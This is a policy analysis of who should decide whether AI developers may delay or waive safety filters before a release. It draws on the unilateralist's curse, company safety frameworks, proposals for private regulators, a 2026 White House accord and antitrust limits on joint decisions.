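A company can have many owners and still be controlled by a few of them. Bostrom's example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the first class, while the other two might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely. But even then, shareholders could hardly meet to consider a two-week waiver, so managers and directors would still make the decision.

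When there are several leading companies, each has less influence over how AI affects the world. If one declines to build a harmful product, Bostrom warns, another "may fill the gap". He considers this a reason to have one leading company, or very few, if both the government and the leading developer are to have substantial influence. The five-developer calculation supports him. But having several companies lets a regulator compare them. If one of five developers says it could not finish a filter on time, the regulator can ask why the other four did.

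### The unilateralist's curse

Companies could grant themselves too many waivers even if none of them cared about profit. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Each can take an action that affects everyone, but each may misjudge whether it would do good. If each acts on personal judgment, the most optimistic person in effect decides for the whole group. In the late 1970s, for example, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Then staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it.

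In the mathematical version, an action has a true value V, and each of N agents estimates it as V plus a random error. F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, meaning that F(x) is the probability of an error no greater than x. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. When V is negative, the probability that a given agent makes this mistake is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the probability that at least one agent does is

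P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One agent acting alone makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

The model fits some waivers better than others. It fits well when a company publishes a dangerous AI system's weights, because the harm is done whether or not others follow, and so the most optimistic company decides for everyone. It fits less well when a company drops a filter that covers only its own customers, because each company that follows usually adds to the harm.

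A company that knows about the curse can correct for it by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best cutoff for a case in which V is random, with a mean of zero and the same spread as the errors. The best cutoff is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. If four developers all used the cutoff of 1, the chance that someone took the harmful action in the example would fall from 50% to 9%. An equally beneficial action, with V at +1, would still go ahead 94% of the time.

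A LessWrong post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that people often forget how much the curse depends on agents being naive. A rational company would notice that its choice matters only if every other company has declined to act, and would take their refusal as a sign that it might be wrong. Suppose that five companies each judge an action correctly 75% of the time, that good and bad actions are equally common, and that mistakes in either direction are equally bad. The post's formulas then imply that a bad action goes ahead 76% of the time if each company follows its own impression, and 43% of the time if each reasons in this way. Deciding by majority vote lowers this to 10%.

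Sharing information weakens the unilateralist's curse when companies disagree because they have seen different evidence. A developer that learns of a competitor's serious jailbreak may realize that its own model has the same flaw and drop its plan to release early. Sharing helps much less when companies weigh the same evidence differently. Bostrom and colleagues point out that disagreements often remain after a full briefing, that the parties may not be able to identify one another, and that the information may itself be dangerous to spread. If all the companies rely on the same faulty test, sharing its results will only make them more confident.

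The companies can also leave the decision to somebody else. In an earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas found that letting the tallest person decide would work nearly as well as the calculated cutoffs, because one person's errors are not biased towards action. They don't recommend this, and prefer a norm of deferring to existing institutions, such as laws, wherever universal deference would remove the curse.

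Critics doubt that deference has a good record. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone, since such a rule would also have held back useful discoveries. It has less force against a narrow rule about safeguards for models that might cause mass deaths, where one mistake could outweigh many successes.

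Unanimous consent, which the Horizon threshold would demand of states, creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic party then decides.

### When each company cites the other

Some companies' safety rules take competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, then judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

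These conditions are better than a general appeal to competition. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, and the clause has no end date. If the other developer later improved its safeguards, the clause would not require OpenAI to restore its own.

To see why the limit on overall risk matters, suppose that terrorists could use either of two companies' models to make a weapon. The yearly risk of a disaster is zero if both models have filters, 4% if one lacks a filter, and 5% if both do, because terrorists with one unfiltered model gain little from a second. If neither model has a filter, each company can truthfully say that restoring its own would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Together they then take responsibility for only two of the five points. An authority over both companies would compare the 5% risk without filters to the zero risk with them, and require both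 filters.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer may not prevent this spiral, because two companies can each believe they are the more protective one, even though at most one can be right. Suppose company A's filter is worth 90 points out of 100 and its security 60, while company B's filter is worth 60 and its security 90. If A thinks filters matter three times as much as security, and B thinks security matters three times as much as filters, each will rate itself as more protective.

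| Stage | A's filter and security | B's filter and security | Average of the four scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 and 60 | 60 and 90 | 75 |
| After the first cuts | 90 and 20 | 20 and 90 | 55 |
| After the second cuts | 60 and 0 | 0 and 60 | 30 |

At the start, A gives itself 82.5 points and B 67.5. A can cut its security to 20 and still give itself 72.5, more than it gives B. B reasons the same way about its filter. After both have made these cuts, A gives B only 37.5 points, which leaves room for another round of cuts. At each step, each company sincerely believes it is more careful than the other. An honest assessment of overall risk would probably stop them before the second round, but a common scale, agreed before anyone wanted a waiver, would protect more reliably.

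Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, competitors are mainly a reason for the company to do more. Appendix A describes three scenarios. In the first two, "highly capable" means a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay development and release as needed while it has a significant lead |
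| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

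The table leaves out the case in which several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic may then have to copy a better safeguard, but it has not promised to wait for one. The second promise can also easily fail to apply, because it depends on every relevant competitor having strong safeguards. If there were four such competitors and each was 90% likely to have strong safeguards, independently of the others, all four would have them only 66% of the time. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each. Under the policy, Anthropic would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but this is a statement of intent that gives outsiders little to enforce.

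### Whether the least careful would set the pace

Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

The argument is strongest against a long, unilateral halt to training. If competitors' effective compute grew ninefold a year, a company that stopped for a year would fall behind by that factor, while a two-week delay would let competitors gain only about 9%. So even if the argument justifies abandoning an indefinite pause, it does not justify launching a model two weeks before its filter is ready. A company that delays a release can also keep using the model for safety research if its internal safeguards are adequate.

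The effect also depends on who pauses. If the leader stops, the frontier may stand still until someone catches up. The leaders will continue if a company in third place stops, so the pause mostly reduces that company's influence. Each company also has to judge whether it is one of the careful ones, and most executives will easily believe that theirs is. If five companies all refuse to wait because each thinks the other four are less careful, this reasoning leads to the race it was supposed to prevent.

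Anthropic is probably right that one company cannot make the industry safe by stopping, so companies need a way to delay together. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally decide which developers must make safety arguments and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Competing private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving this job to several private organizations. A legislature would set up a government commission to license them. Each organization would publish safety and security standards, and developers could choose one to join. The organizations would audit their members once a year, and the commission would periodically audit the organizations.

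A certified developer would be protected from tort liability, meaning lawsuits for damages, when customers misuse its models. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from the developer's own use of a model. The private regulator could withdraw this protection from a member that broke the rules. If a regulator was negligent, for example by ignoring violations, the commission could revoke its license, and all its members would lose protection.

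Ball argues that a shared penalty gives developers a reason not to join whichever regulator is most lenient. If one member of a lax regulator causes a major harm, every other member may lose its protection. Suppose each member has an independent 2% chance per year of causing such a harm. A developer that was the only member would face a 2% annual chance of losing its protection, while one with four fellow members would face nearly 10%.

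This should discourage companies from joining a regulator with a terrible reputation. It works less well when every major developer joins the same one, because the commission might hesitate to remove the whole industry's protection at once. The penalty also tends to come after a disaster, so a regulator could grant dozens of unwise waivers before one visibly failed.

A developer that can change regulators can also keep asking until one grants a waiver. If five private regulators would each wrongly grant a waiver 10% of the time, a developer that asked all five in turn would get one 41% of the time. Regulators should therefore have to share their refusals, and a developer should not be able to switch while its request is pending or soon after a refusal.

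Protection from lawsuits also weakens a developer's own reasons to be careful. In the earlier example, a company that would bear a tenth of the harm wanted a $1 billion safeguard once the chance of danger reached 50%. Halving the company's share of the harm would raise that threshold to 67%. The private regulator has to compensate with stricter standards. It could also suspend the legal protection during a waiver, so that developers would apply for one only when they were confident in their models.

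Ball recognizes that private regulators will need experts from the industry, some of whom will own shares in the companies they oversee. He suggests making them sell those shares and limiting how many staff may come from AI companies. The pool of experts is small. Since contributing to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ball has moved to OpenAI and another contributor has moved to Anthropic.

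State legislators have considered parts of this approach. In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have created private certifying bodies much like the ones Ball proposes. California's AB 1405 concerned the registration and conduct of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315 appears closer to California's SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* says has already inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois. None of SB 813, AB 1405 and SB 315 seems to give an auditor a veto over a release.

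Only an auditor with a veto can refuse a waiver. An auditor with access to a company can discover that a filter is missing. If the auditor also publishes a report, it can embarrass the company, and if it can withdraw a certificate, it can penalize the company for the omission.

### Attempts at joint control in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. OpenAI began its pilot in November, but it still decides on waivers itself.

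President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as signatories. Neither Microsoft nor any Chinese developer was among them.

The voluntary accord calls for four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, and an internal team is to check that the monitoring works. The company is also to hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and to appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

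The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes text under which the auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended". This wording leaves a large gap for waivers. If executives decide to leave a filter off until 15 March, the filter is operating as they intended, and an auditor could truthfully report no fault. The auditor would need a fixed standard, set by someone other than the executives, to report that a safeguard was missing.

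According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who apply six different standards. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and those meetings could produce a shared rule on waivers. The accord also says it may make sense to turn its steps into law as the technology develops.

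The administration's AI task force has since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An auditor would make part of the accord harder to ignore, but each company could still waive its own safeguards unless the auditor also gained the power to object before a release.

### Whether competitors may agree on waivers

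Competition law makes joint decisions by companies risky. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay a product can look like an agreement to restrict supply. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public.

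How easily the companies can defend an agreement depends on what it covers. Sharing a method for testing filters is fairly easy to defend, because every company remains free to compete. A common minimum standard is harder to defend, especially if small developers cannot afford to meet it. The riskiest arrangement would be a committee of competitors that voted on whether one of them could launch on a given date, because its members would learn a rival's launch date and could profit by voting no.

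Ball warns that companies may violate antitrust law even by sharing information about safety work directly with each other. Ball would instead use a government or private body as a go-between. That body could collect evidence from each company and decide on a waiver without telling the others about the company's products or dates. It would still need to be independent of the companies, because competitors can also break the law through an organization they control.

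Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intends to challenge their plan. A statute would give them more certainty. Bostrom suggested that the government waive antitrust enforcement to let a single leader buy its rivals. Competitors who want to coordinate on safety need a much narrower permission, covering evidence on safeguards but not prices, customers or product plans.

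### One request, decided four ways

The developer in the earlier example wants to launch to vetted customers on 1 March, but its weapons filter won't be ready until 15 March. Four other companies sell similar models. We assume that every judge, whether a company, panel member or public official, independently approves 10% of unjustified requests and 90% of justified ones.

| Who decides | Unjustified requests approved | Justified requests approved | Main weakness |
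|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | 10% | 90% | It profits from saying yes, so its real error rate is probably higher |
| All five developers, unanimously | 0.001% | 59% | Competitors can gain by refusing, and competition law may forbid the vote |
| A shared private body, by majority of a panel of three | 3% | 97% | Its members pay for it and may leave |
| The same panel, then a public official, who must both approve | 0.3% | 87% | It takes longer, and the official may face political pressure |

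Letting the developer decide alone is fastest, and it may be adequate if the developer can show that a substitute protects the public equally well. But it is the worst choice in the table for a waiver that increases risk. Anthropic's requirement that its board and trustees approve reports relying heavily on marginal risk would improve the figures somewhat, but it would not stop a less careful competitor.

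Requiring unanimous consent almost eliminates mistaken approvals, but real competitors would approve fewer justified requests than the table shows, because a company that expected to lose sales could always find a safety reason to refuse.

The shared private body looks best on these numbers. Three experts who judge independently are better than one, and the body would share a government's advantage of seeing requests from several companies. But its mistakes would also spread, because a panel that wrongly accepted one developer's excuse would have to accept it from the other four. The body could also bind only the companies that joined.

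Adding a public official would reduce mistaken approvals tenfold and allow the decision to bind companies outside the private scheme. Some justified requests would fail, but the usual result would be a two-week delay. The official should have a fixed deadline, as in federal reviews.

The official should not be able to overrule the panel's refusal. If approval from either were enough, about 12% of unjustified requests would succeed, more than if a neutral company decided alone. A developer that failed to persuade the panel's experts could then lobby the official.
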